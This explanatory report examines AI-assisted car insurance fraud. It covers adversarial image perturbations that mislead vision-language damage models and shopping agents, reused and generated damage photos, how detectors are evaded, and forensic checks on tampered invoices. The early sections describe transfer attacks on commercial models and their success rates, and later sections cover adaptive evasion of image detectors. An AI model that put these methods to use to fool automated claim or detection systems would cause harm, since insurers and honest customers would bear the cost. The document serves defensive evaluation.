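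Vision-language models seem to be more exposed. An attacker with full access to such a model can use the repeated attack almost unchanged. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that was given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. By the eighth step, the model favoured "go". The same method could make it answer "eject", which the designers of a traffic system may not expect. A claims system that reads a model's free text should reject any answer outside its list of damage types.

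Attacks can also transfer to commercial models whose internals are secret. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered the first picture in each of 1,000 pairs so that a model would describe it as if it were the second. They calculated the changes using only open image encoders. In August 2026 the attack succeeded 61% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

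These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. The average similarity between the model's description and the intended one was only 0.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, under a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, a comparable attack succeeded about 3% to 15% of the time against slightly older commercial models. An insurance fraudster needs a specific wrong answer, such as "cracked bumper" instead of "dented bumper", so the strict figures may be the better guide. On the other hand, a dent and a crack are more alike than two unrelated pictures, which could make the change easier, but neither paper tested this kind of change.

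Compression and filtering are less effective against these newer attacks than resizing was in 2017. Jia and colleagues repeated their test on 100 pairs with six commercial models:

| Processing of the altered picture | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Median filter (replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) | 60.5% |
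| DISCO (a trained model that tries to remove perturbations) | 58.7% |

The attack may be more robust because it does not depend on one encoder or one exposure. Jia and colleagues calculated each change using several encoders and simulated variations in brightness and colour. Without those variations, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. They did not print and re-photograph the pictures, so the 2017 results remain more relevant evidence on whether an attack survives that process.

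*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) is the closest financial test. In it, a dishonest merchant alters the photo of an expensive product so that an AI shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item picks the expensive one. When the attacker had full access to the agent's underlying model, the agent chose the expensive item in 82% of 200 simulated scenarios, compared with 4% with the original photos and 7% with random noise. Attacks developed on several surrogate models together transferred to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35% to 41% of the time, compared with 9% to 13% for attacks developed on a single surrogate. Those three target models are now old, and the attacker's task was easier because they knew the layout of the shop's page.

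JPEG compression, tested as a defence, reduced the full-access attack's success rate only from 82% to 72%, and blurring reduced it to 68%. A separate verification step before the agent acted reduced it to 12%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on honest pages from 96% to 88%. An insurer could similarly compare the damage model's output with the claimant's description or a second model's estimate, but this would probably delay some honest claims.

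### Would a fraudster bother?

A search of preprints found no attack of this kind on a car-damage model, but one may exist in a journal or in an insurer's private tests. It is unknown how often small pixel changes would fool a working claims system.

This gap in knowledge may not matter much, because a fraudster would probably find it far easier to fake the damage. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (Li, Shen and Dong, 2018) describes a fraud check for photo claims that was designed to address repeated claims for the same damage. Qian and Kang's results also suggest that crude methods work better for attackers with few resources. Writing "Best Deal" across the product photo worked 13% to 19% of the time on the commercial models, better than a perturbation from a single surrogate model.

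The computation took only about 45 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor in Qian and Kang's experiment. It is much harder to find surrogate models that resemble the insurer's and to learn whether the altered photo works. Unless the upload page returns an estimate immediately, each trial requires filing a real claim in somebody's name. A generated dent, by comparison, requires no knowledge of the damage model.

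Still, a perturbed photo has one advantage over a fake. It shows the right car with real, recent damage, and an inspector who visits the car will find a dent there too. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the mole, where better identity checks push the clinic towards altering genuine photos. (Software that looks for edited images might notice the changed pixels, but that would need testing.)

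A handler who opens the file still sees a small dent next to an estimate for a new bumper, so the attack is useful mainly where the insurer pays claims automatically, without human review. It can also work where the photo is ambiguous enough that a person would accept either answer, such as when a thin line could be a scratch or a crack.

For a driver with one claim, the sceptic is probably right. The objection is weaker for a dishonest repairer or an organised group, who see many estimates and can spread the effort of building a good surrogate over many claims. It will also weaken as insurers get better at catching reused and generated photos. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each medical image when it is taken, so that any later change to the file would show. An insurer whose own app takes the photo could do the same. The attacker would then have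 to tamper with the app, alter the car itself or photograph an altered picture on a screen. In 2017, re-photographing was the step that small perturbations survived least well.

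## Car-damage photos that are reused, edited or generated

A damage-assessment model can describe a photo accurately and still support a false claim. Auto Express' *AI drives major rise in car insurance fraud as criminals fake evidence* describes a case in which somebody edited a photo of a van to show a damaged bumper. The insurer LV= received the edited photo with an invoice for more than £1,000. The original photo was on social media.

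To catch this, LV= needed to know where the photo came from and whether anyone had changed it. Fraudsters can reuse a genuine photo from another claim, edit a genuine photo or generate the whole scene, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### Matching a photo to earlier claims

Exact copies of an earlier file are easy to find, but cropping or re-saving a photo changes the file, and a second photo of the same scratch is a new file. A matching system therefore has to compare what the pictures show.

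Li and colleagues built such a system in 2018 to catch customers who claim twice for the same damage or claim with a picture of somebody else's car. The team collected 1,790 pictures of damaged cars from Google, Bing and Baidu to develop a damage detector. They also used phones to photograph 92 cars with minor damage in public car parks, taking four or five pictures of each. Every set included two pictures of the same damage, one to represent the original claim and the other the repeat.

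The system finds the damage with a version of YOLO. A network trained to recognise everyday objects then converts the damaged area into a long list of numbers that describes its appearance, and does the same for the whole car. The system joins the two lists and compares the result with the lists for all the earlier pictures, using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because their proportions match, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The earlier picture with the highest score is the best match, and if that score is high enough, a person looks at the old claim.

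To test this, Li and colleagues used one damage picture of each car as the new claim and searched the rest. When the system compared only whole cars, its best match was the right car for 18 of the 92 (19.6%). Adding the damaged area raised this to 52 (56.5%), which makes sense because many cars look alike but few have the same scratch. Versions that also compared colours were right only 41% to 47% of the time, perhaps because so many cars are the same colour.

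The damage detector was poor by current standards. On the web pictures, one of the better versions found 82% of the damage, but only 38% of its marks were correct. Even so, matching worked almost as well with the detector's marks as with hand-drawn ones.

A large insurer would have to search millions of pictures, not a few hundred, and would find many more lookalikes. Newer image networks would probably match better. However, every new claim in the test had a true match in the database, so the results don't show how often the system would wrongly match an honest customer's scratch to somebody else's. A tester should include many cars that have never been in a claim.

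The evidence on how common reuse is comes mostly from companies that sell ways to detect it. Ventavid, a vendor, has compiled figures largely from Verisk. In one case an appraiser used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years, and insurers paid more than $1 million. Another photo appeared in 44 claims. The compilation also gives a 2026 rate of 5 duplicates per 1,000 images, with 1 in 5,000 taken from the internet, but the period it covers is unclear. Some duplicates are presumably innocent, for example when two insurers hold the same picture of a collision between their customers.

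Matching cannot help when the false picture is new, as generated pictures usually are. A person or a program then has to judge the picture itself.

### People judging altered crash photos

The actuarial consultancy Milliman tested how well people recognise generated images for its motor insurance report, *Accidents that never happened* (2025). Niels van der Laan, a Milliman partner, described the test in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Participants looked at twenty pictures, including flat tyres, hail damage, broken bumpers and a broken mirror, and decided which were fake. On average they got 46% right. Neither age nor experience with AI or fraud detection made a significant difference.

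Milliman's own summary of the report, however, gives human accuracy as 50%. Neither source explains the difference, which is less than five percentage points. The 50% could be a round figure for "no better than chance", or the two figures could come from different groups of participants, since the web page with the summary invites visitors to take a photo test.

An average score is of limited use to an insurer because it combines missed frauds with false accusations. If half the pictures were fake, a person could score 50% either by calling every picture real and missing every fraud, or by calling every picture fake and accusing every honest customer. With only twenty pictures, a few very convincing fakes or odd-looking real photos could also pull everyone's score below half. The test is good evidence that handlers shouldn't rely on their eyes to spot fakes, but it doesn't measure how many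 a claims department would miss.

Milliman also tried off-the-shelf detection tools, with "mixed results". Checking a photo's metadata (the date, device and other details stored in the file) sometimes helped but was easy to get around, and more advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. The summary gives no scores for individual tools. It warns that many online detectors require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data.

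Van der Laan thinks people and software should work together because they notice different things. His example is a photo of a broken wing mirror in which the reflection shows the mirror intact. A person can spot this fairly easily, but a detector may miss it.

### How image detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of real and generated pictures. They rely mainly on traces too faint for people to see. For example, a camera's sensor adds characteristic fine noise to every photo, while image generators tend to smooth fine noise away or leave their own regular patterns.

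Many generators are latent diffusion models, which create or change content in a compressed form of a picture. An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller set of numbers, and a decoder turns the model's result back into pixels. Together they are called an autoencoder. The compressed form can hold little sensor noise, so the decoder's output is slightly too smooth all over.

Some detectors use the autoencoder itself and need no training. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, describe the basic score:

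score = d(x, D(E(x)))

The picture x goes through the encoder E and the decoder D, and d measures how different the result looks from the original. A picture that this decoder produced should change little when it goes through again, while a real photo loses more detail. With invented numbers, a generated picture might score 0.01 and a real photo 0.04, so a threshold of 0.02 would separate them. This works best if the insurer has the autoencoder from the generator the fraudster used.

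A detector of either kind usually gives one score for the whole picture. This is a problem for car claims because someone who adds a dent to a photo of an intact bumper may leave more than 95% of the picture unchanged.

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors trained on fully generated pictures detect partial edits. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the BR-Gen dataset, their best detector reached 0.86 and their weakest 0.64. They conclude that detectors can reliably catch medium and large edits. But for four of the five editing methods in BR-Gen, the edit covered 56% of the picture on average, far more than a dent would. *SurFITR* (2026), a dataset of forged surveillance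 images, uses only local edits because its creators found that full-frame edits were comparatively easy to detect.

### The inpainting-exchange experiment

Inpainting replaces a selected area of a picture with generated content. When a latent diffusion model does this, the whole picture normally passes through its autoencoder, so an edit to the bumper also slightly changes the doors, the road and the sky. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, suspected that detectors were responding to these background changes rather than to the fake content.

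To find out, they built 30,000 matched sets of three pictures, 90,000 in all. Each set contains a real photo, the same photo after ordinary inpainting, and a version they call INP-X (inpainting exchange), which has the same generated content but the original pixels everywhere else. They saved all three as JPEGs in the same way, so a detector could not use the file format to tell them apart. A detector that recognises generated content should flag the two edited versions about equally often.

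The photos show faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes. Half of the edits cover less than 5% of the picture, so they are closer than most BR-Gen edits to the size of a dent in a car photo.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary inpainting | Accuracy, INP-X | Edited pictures caught, ordinary | Edited pictures caught, INP-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
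| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

For an insurer trying to catch fakes, Hive was worse than a coin toss: it caught about a tenth of the edited pictures, when chance would have caught half. Its overall accuracy still reached 55%, but only because it passed more than 99% of the real photos. An insurer using such a detector would see very few false alarms and might conclude that it was working well.

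B-Free, designed to avoid misleading cues of this kind, did much better but was weak on small edits. When the edit covered no more than a fifth of the picture, B-Free caught 56% of the INP-X pictures, compared with 96% after ordinary inpainting. Nebioglu and colleagues call this a collapse towards chance, which seems too harsh because B-Free also passed about 98% of real photos. But a detector that misses nearly half of these small edits is still a weak defence against fake dents.

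The team then varied the content and the background separately to confirm the cause. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of untouched real photos but 91% of real photos that had gone through the autoencoder with no fake content added. It still flagged 88% of inpainted pictures after the researchers put the real content back and left the processed background. A detector may therefore also flag an honest customer's photo of real damage if a phone app has sharpened or cleaned it up with a similar autoencoder, although the experiment did not include such apps.

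After moderate JPEG compression, blurring or an added spot of light, Hive's accuracy stayed at 88% or more and Sightengine's at 69% or more, so ordinary loss of quality does not explain the results.

People were also less likely to notice INP-X edits. In a test with 153 participants, they judged 64% of the ordinary inpainted pictures, 56% of the INP-X pictures and 28% of the real photos to be edited. They did better than guessing, because they suspected INP-X pictures twice as often as real photos, though Nebioglu and colleagues consider the 56% close to guessing. They caught far more INP-X pictures than Hive did, but they also wrongly suspected more than a quarter of the real photos.

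Retraining helped only partly. The team trained four models on INP-X pictures, and the best was 75% accurate on such pictures. Another model, trained on an equal mix of both kinds of edit, was 68% accurate on INP-X but only 58% when the edits came from an inpainting model absent from its training data.

A model trained only on cut-outs of the edited areas gave a more promising result for insurers, as it was right on 89% of similar cut-outs. A fake dent has to be where the damage model will find it, so an insurer could cut out each area of reported damage and check it separately. Existing detectors may not be good enough for this, as Hive scored only 60% and Sightengine 65% when given only the edited area. The researchers also knew exactly where each edit was, and none of their four sources is a collection of damaged cars.

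The benchmark's three inpainting models are fairly old, and its design cannot cover commercial editors that redraw the whole picture. Those editors should leave the background trace that detectors rely on. Pandolfini and colleagues note that chat-based tools often work this way, so a claimant who asks a chatbot to add a dent may be easier to catch. But Nebioglu and colleagues found that some widely used editing tools already preserve the background, and that detectors did almost as badly on those tools' ordinary output as on INP-X. A fraudster could therefore benefit from this weakness without knowing about it.

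### Compression and deliberate evasion

Most claim photos have been compressed or resized before a detector receives them. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on fully generated images at several levels of JPEG quality. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real pictures and the share of generated pictures that a detector classifies correctly.

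| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 74.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% |

CuRe is the paper's own method, so it would be good for another team to repeat the result. Still, the table suggests that compression need not ruin a detector. GAPL and CuRe are almost equal on clean files but nearly 16 points apart at the lowest quality, so an insurer should test detectors with pictures from its own upload page.

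Detection also depends on which generator made the image, and newer generators are not always harder to detect. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector called FPD scored 74% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 under heavy compression and 82% on images from the newer FLUX.2. With weaker compression, it was nearly perfect on images from Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.

Test data can also mislead. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector appeared to improve when the pictures were compressed, partly because the real and generated pictures had different file formats. The improvement halved once the researchers re-saved all the pictures in the same way. An insurer could easily make the same mistake by testing a detector on phone JPEGs from its claim files and fakes saved straight from a generator.

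*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a broader test with 108,750 real pictures and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. The test applies 36 kinds of change, such as cropping, resizing and blurring. A motor insurer could copy the design but would need to add photos of damaged cars and photos with small edits.

An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, is harder to withstand than these changes, which are not attempts to deceive it. Demchenko and colleagues made invisible changes to generated pictures so that an autoencoder would reproduce them less accurately. This substantially weakened all three reconstruction-based detectors they tested, even after the pictures were compressed and blurred. Because these detectors work on the same principle, an attacker does not need to know which one an insurer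 uses.

Trained classifiers have similar problems. *RAID* (2025) contains 216,000 images altered to fool seven detectors. The images also weakened every other detector the team tested. A fraudster without such expertise is less certain to fool a particular detector. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image processing exposed weaknesses in all six detectors they tested, but the weaknesses differed between detectors and a single attempt was unreliable. The upload page should therefore not show the detector's verdict, because a claimant who can see it can keep trying.

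### How confident insurers are

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) includes a survey, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, of 300 US claims professionals, all at manager level or above. Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers, and the survey records opinions rather than measured detection rates. Some respondents worked in life insurance or reinsurance, where car photos hardly matter.

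Of the 300 respondents, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32% were very confident about deepfakes. In the detector experiments, however, wholly generated pictures are usually easier to catch than small edits. The respondents may have had older, cruder edits in mind, which often left visible traces. Their confidence is also hard to reconcile with the belief, held by 66%, that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often.

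Many insurers seem to rely on the kind of tool that did badly with INP-X. In Verisk's survey, 65% of respondents said their companies used detection tools from vendors, and 58% said they used general consumer tools. According to Nebioglu and colleagues, Hive and Sightengine are among the first services a non-expert finds when searching for a detector. When Verisk asked about problems, 38% of respondents said tools miss too much fraud, and 35% said they produce too many false positives.

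Verisk also asked 1,000 US consumers which changes to a claim photo were acceptable. About half accepted adjusting brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, 15% accepted exaggerating the damage, and 13% accepted creating a photo of damage that never happened. People may say they accept edits that they wouldn't make themselves. Still, a detector that checks only whether a photo was edited will flag many customers who just wanted to make the damage easier to see.

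A detector's result is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate further. Claims Journal (2026) advises that an insurer needs real evidence of fraud to deny a claim, not just a software flag.

### Controlling how the photo is taken

An insurer can make false pictures harder to submit, instead of examining submitted ones for traces of editing. The law firm Debevoise recommends several such preventive measures in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), but gives no figures for how well they work.

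One defence is to require photos from several angles and distances, with an object of known size, such as a bank card, next to the damage. A fake dent's depth, reflections and position relative to the number plate then have to be consistent across all the pictures. This would probably expose careless edits, but image generators are getting better at keeping a scene consistent. Consistent photos also do not prove that the damage is recent, because a real dent from two years ago would pass the same check.

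Debevoise also suggests asking for the original files, whose metadata can reveal that a photo is older than the accident. But metadata is easy to change, and it can also be missing for innocent reasons. Shift Technology, which sells fraud detection software, has seen honest policyholders submit screenshots and photos cropped to highlight the damage. *When images lie*, from the German insurers' association GDV, recommends checking whether the photos, dates, invoices and description fit together, and warns that a single suspicious detail does not prove fraud.

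Guided live capture goes further by having the customer open a secure link and take the photos on the spot. Truepic, which sells such a system, blocks access to the phone's stored pictures and checks the VIN, time, location and device. This stops a claimant from uploading a generated or borrowed photo. It cannot prove that the camera was pointed at the car, because somebody could photograph a good screen or print, so the insurer depends on software that recognises recaptured pictures. A correct time and place also don't show when the damage happened. According to its own figures, Truepic has saved warranty companies millions of dollars in claims.

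Signed provenance data lets an insurer detect changes made to a photo after it was taken, much like the digital fingerprints that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested for medical images. The camera or app signs a fingerprint of the photo with a secret key, and the insurer uses the matching public key to check that the file is unchanged. This would expose an INP-X edit or a small adversarial perturbation as easily as a crude forgery, as long as the attacker cannot obtain a valid signature for the altered file.

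However, a signature is evidence about the file, not the scene, so a signed photo can still be a photo of a screen or an old dent. Some legitimate editing software adds a new signed record of its changes, so the insurer has to read the history and decide which changes to accept. A missing signature means little, because many phones don't add one and some apps remove it.

A live video inspection is harder to prepare fakes for because the adjuster chooses each view. The adjuster can ask the driver to walk round the car, zoom in on the number plate, then run a hand along the bumper. A recorded video that the customer uploads later doesn't give the adjuster this control. Neither kind of video can prove who caused the damage or whether it happened on the date in the claim, and someone may one day alter live video convincingly enough to pass. Van der Laan also suggests asking for video, and mentions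 telematics, data recorded by the car that may show how the damage occurred.

Visiting the car would settle whether the bumper is dented, but would remove much of the saving from photo claims. An insurer could use guided capture for every claim and keep live video and visits for expensive or doubtful ones. Debevoise warns against controls that deny legitimate claims or badly delay them. Some customers have old phones or poor connections, so failing to complete a guided capture should not count as evidence of fraud.

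### Damage erased before cover begins

These controls may come too late if the false photo is in the insurance application. Van der Laan describes a fraudster who edits a photo of a badly damaged car to make the car look new, buys all-risk cover and later claims for the damage. He thinks this may be an even greater risk in the Dutch market than fake damage in claims.

The later claim would be hard to fault. The photo is genuine, it shows the right car, and an inspector will find the damage where the claimant reported it. As the interviewer pointed out to van der Laan, Dutch motor insurers often send customers to a particular garage. A mechanic there would notice that the car did not have a generated dent, but would have no such reason to doubt a real dent that had been erased from the application photo. The damage model would also describe both photos correctly, reporting "no damage" for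 the edited application photo and "dent, rear door" for the claim.

Detectors that look at the whole picture may miss a removed dent, just as they miss an added one, because both are local edits. Controlling how customers take the first photos is better protection. Truepic offers its guided capture for underwriting as well as for claims. An insurer can also check supposedly new damage for rust or dirt, and compare the car with pictures from earlier claims or sales adverts.

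A tester should therefore photograph damaged cars, edit the damage out of the photos and submit them with applications for cover. The insurer should keep every application photo exactly as the customer uploaded it, because the insurer may have no reason to examine the photo until a claim arrives months later.

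## Invoices, receipts and reports with altered text

Photo claims usually come with documents, which a claimant can also edit. Suppose a garage repairs a dented bumper and charges £250 for labour, £150 for paint and materials and £80 in VAT, for a total of £480. Before sending the invoice to the insurer, the claimant changes the total to £1,480. Similar edits could change the date on a receipt or the findings in an engineer's report.

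### Five kinds of tampering

*Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (Dhouib, Buscaldi and colleagues, 2026) defines five common ways to alter a document image. A forger could use any of them in changing this invoice.

| Kind of tampering | Possible use on the invoice | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-move: copying part of the image to another place in it | Copy the "1" from the £150 charge to the total | Two digits with identical specks and blur, or a digit slightly off its line |
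| Splicing: pasting in part of another document | Take "1,480" from another garage's invoice | A different font, paper colour or sharpness |
| Insertion: adding new text | Type "1," before "480" | Edges too crisp for a scan, or uneven spacing |
| Inpainting: erasing text and filling the gap to match the background | Remove the pound sign to make room | A smooth patch with no paper grain |
| Coverage: hiding text under a similar blank patch | Hide the VAT line, which no longer fits the total | A faint seam, or the same paper texture in two places |

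The layout can also reveal the edit. Totals usually line up on the right, so the extra digit has to go on the left, where it may crowd the pound sign or stick out of the column.

Compression data can reveal edits that are invisible on screen. A JPEG file stores a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block, the software calculates 64 numbers called DCT (discrete cosine transform) coefficients, which describe the coarse and fine detail in the block. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result:

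stored value = round(coefficient / step size)

When the customer edits a scanned invoice and saves it again, the untouched parts go through this rounding twice. Suppose the step size was 10 in the first save and 6 in the second. After the first save, the coefficients are multiples of 10, so the second save stores 10 as 2, 20 as 3, 30 as 5, 40 as 7 and 50 as 8. The values 1, 4 and 6 hardly ever occur. A newly typed digit goes through only the second save, so its blocks can contain those values. A digit copied from elsewhere on the invoice has been through both saves, but it may no longer line up with the original grid of blocks.

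Compression evidence of an edit is easily lost. A photo of a printout gives the whole page one new compression history. If the customer directly edits the text in a garage's PDF, there may be no earlier JPEG to compare with.

### How a detector locates the altered area

Most tampering detectors search for places that do not match their surroundings. One example is DiffNet, which Dhouib, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding*. One branch of the network processes the pixels, and another processes the DCT coefficients and step sizes. After combining them, the network applies filters whose weights add up to zero:

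response = | Σ wᵢ fᵢ |, where Σ wᵢ = 0

Here fᵢ is the value of a feature (a property the network has learned to measure) at each of several neighbouring points, and wᵢ is the weight for that point. A simple filter might have a weight of −1 at the centre and 1/8 at each of the eight surrounding points. If the feature is 200 at all nine points, the response is 0. If it is 184 at the centre and 200 elsewhere, the response is 16. The filter therefore cancels out a feature that is uniform across the invoice but preserves a local mismatch.

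The network turns these responses into a probability that each pixel was tampered with. The software marks the pixels above a threshold and can draw a box around each cluster, ideally around the "1," in "1,480".

A wholly generated invoice may contain no such mismatch. If the customer asks an image generator for a £1,480 invoice, the same process produces the total, the logo, the address and the blank paper. A detector that looks for local mismatches may therefore find nothing, but that isn't evidence that the invoice is genuine.

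The alternative is to classify the whole image, as many detectors for photographs do, but this can be unreliable on documents. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark for detecting text-heavy images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2, has 8,602 images in six categories, including receipts and tables. Five detectors were tested on it without further training, and those that did well in some categories often failed in others. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to detectors learning the traces of the particular generators in their training data.

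### Unfamiliar sources, methods and languages

*TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on both local edits and wholly generated images. Its benchmark contains 45,971 fake images and 45,514 real ones, including documents, identity cards and photographs of signs. A detector has to classify each image as real, locally altered or wholly generated.

The table gives each trained detector's accuracy on an ordinary test set and the change, in percentage points, on three sets that differ from the training data. One has image sources absent from training, another has three unfamiliar tampering methods, and the third has ten unfamiliar languages.

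| Detector | Ordinary test set | Unseen sources | Unseen methods | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 76.2% | −4.5 | −11.4 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 75.4% | −6.9 | −12.9 | +4.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.6% | −7.8 | −10.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.5% | −5.2 | −14.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | −8.0 | −5.5 | +6.0 |
| FakeShield | 70.5% | −8.5 | −13.0 | −0.2 |
| FakeShield with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | −8.0 | −5.5 | +6.0 |
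| SIDA | 71.2% | −9.0 | −13.7 | −0.8 |
| SIDA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2% | −7.8 | −5.6 | +6.0 |
| TextShield-R1 | 88.1% | −15.2 | +0.7 | −2.6 |

TextShield-R1, the team's own detector, performed well on unseen methods but had the largest drop on unseen sources. Its lead over the next-best detector shrank from 8.9 points on the ordinary test set to 0.6. This matters to insurers because garages use many invoice layouts, and a claim may include one the detector has never processed.

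The changes also reflect how hard each set is. Most detectors did better on unseen languages, presumably because those images were easier in some other way. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester would need to run the same images through detectors trained with those languages and detectors trained without them.

Qu and colleagues also tested six general-purpose models that had not been trained on the benchmark. GPT-4o, now an old model, did best of the six on the ordinary test set, scoring 51.7%. If that set has the benchmark's even split of real and fake images, a model could score about 50% by calling every image real.

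Locating the altered text was harder than classifying the image. On the ordinary test set, the area TextShield-R1 marked had an average overlap of 57.8% with the altered area, while no other detector exceeded 18.2%. Part of its advantage comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into characters and records their positions. The model outputs the text it classifies as altered, such as "1,480", and the OCR software supplies the exact location. The overlap fell to 42.7% without OCR. The version with OCR reached 61.0% for unseen sources and 68.3% for unseen methods, but only 40.6% for unseen languages.

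### Forgeries made by rules and by people

Training a detector takes many forgeries, but few human-made ones are public, so researchers have written programs that alter genuine documents according to rules. DocTamper, the usual source of training data, contains about 170,000 images made this way.

Dhouib and colleagues identify two faults in forgeries made by a program. The pasted text may differ from its surroundings in font or noise, and the program may cut through a character or include part of its neighbour. On the garage invoice, a program might copy a "1" from a bold heading along with a sliver of the next digit. A person would more likely copy a "1" from another price and tidy the edges. A detector trained on the program's forgeries can learn to recognise these faults and then miss the careful forgery.

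TDoc-2.8M, a set of about 2.8 million altered and genuine images, was built to provide better training data. The program that made it pastes a piece of a document only if it passes checks by two networks. One checks whether two pieces look alike, and the other checks whether a piece cleanly encloses its characters. The first network learned from pairs of nearby pieces on the same line, which usually match, and from pieces elsewhere, which usually don't. Five people compared samples of these pairs and agreed with the intended match in 97.1% of 3,500 judgements.

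The researchers trained seven detectors on forgeries made from the same source documents, changing only the method of tampering. They tested the detectors on three collections of human-made forgeries and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Image-level F1 is calculated over whole documents and pixel F1 over individual pixels. Training on the new data raised pixel F1 by an average of 23.1% relative to the best earlier method.

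The gain was largest for the FFDN detector on FindItAgain, a receipt dataset, where its pixel F1 rose from 11.9 to 25.5 out of 100. The image-level percentages fit a test set with 35 altered receipts, which would mean FFDN went from catching 18 of them with 17 false alarms to catching 20 with 9. Fewer false alarms would help an insurer, but FFDN still missed 15 altered receipts.

DiffNet, trained on the same data, reached a pixel F1 of 30.7 on FindItAgain. It found about a quarter of the altered pixels, and about 41% of the pixels it marked had been altered. In the DiffNet paper, Dhouib and colleagues write that edits are hardest to detect on blank backgrounds, like the one behind the extra digit on the garage invoice, when the forger has also disguised the traces.

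A low pixel F1 can understate how useful a detector is. Suppose the new "1," covers 300 pixels and the detector marks 900 pixels, covering the whole of "1,480". Pixel F1 is 50, but a claims handler would know where to look.

AI edits may be easier to locate than careful manual edits. FFDN's training on TDoc-2.8M included no AI edits, yet it averaged a pixel F1 of 84.1 on edits from three AI tools. This comparison is rough because the AI and manual edits were tested on different documents.

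Training on real forgeries helps too. On FindIt, an older collection of receipts altered by volunteers, six detectors averaged a pixel F1 of 17.9 after training on TDoc-2.8M alone. In a similar test, detectors also trained on forgeries from FindIt averaged 42.9. The gain was smaller on FindItAgain, where the corresponding averages were 14.1 and 21.6. An insurer with a file of confirmed forgeries could do the same, as long as it keeps some for testing.

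### The GenText-Forensics challenge

The 2026 GenText-Forensics challenge, a competition at the ACM Multimedia conference, tested complete systems. According to its *Challenge Significance*, entrants had to decide whether an image was forged, locate the altered area and explain the finding in a report. The challenge's *Datasets* lists over 20,000 images in six languages and more than 100 forgery methods. The images include financial and medical documents, but also product labels and street signs.

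Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, give the formula for the final score:

score = 0.3 × detection + 0.4 × localisation + 0.15 × explanation + 0.15 × report quality

*Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, which scored 63.8 out of 100 on the hidden test set. On images the team had held back from the training data, the system classified 99.6% correctly (averaged over real and forged images) and earned 69.9 of the 85 points available without the report-quality component. Even if it received no points for report quality on the hidden test, 63.8 is clearly lower than 69.9. An insurer that tests a detector only on images held back from the training data could easily overestimate its performance.

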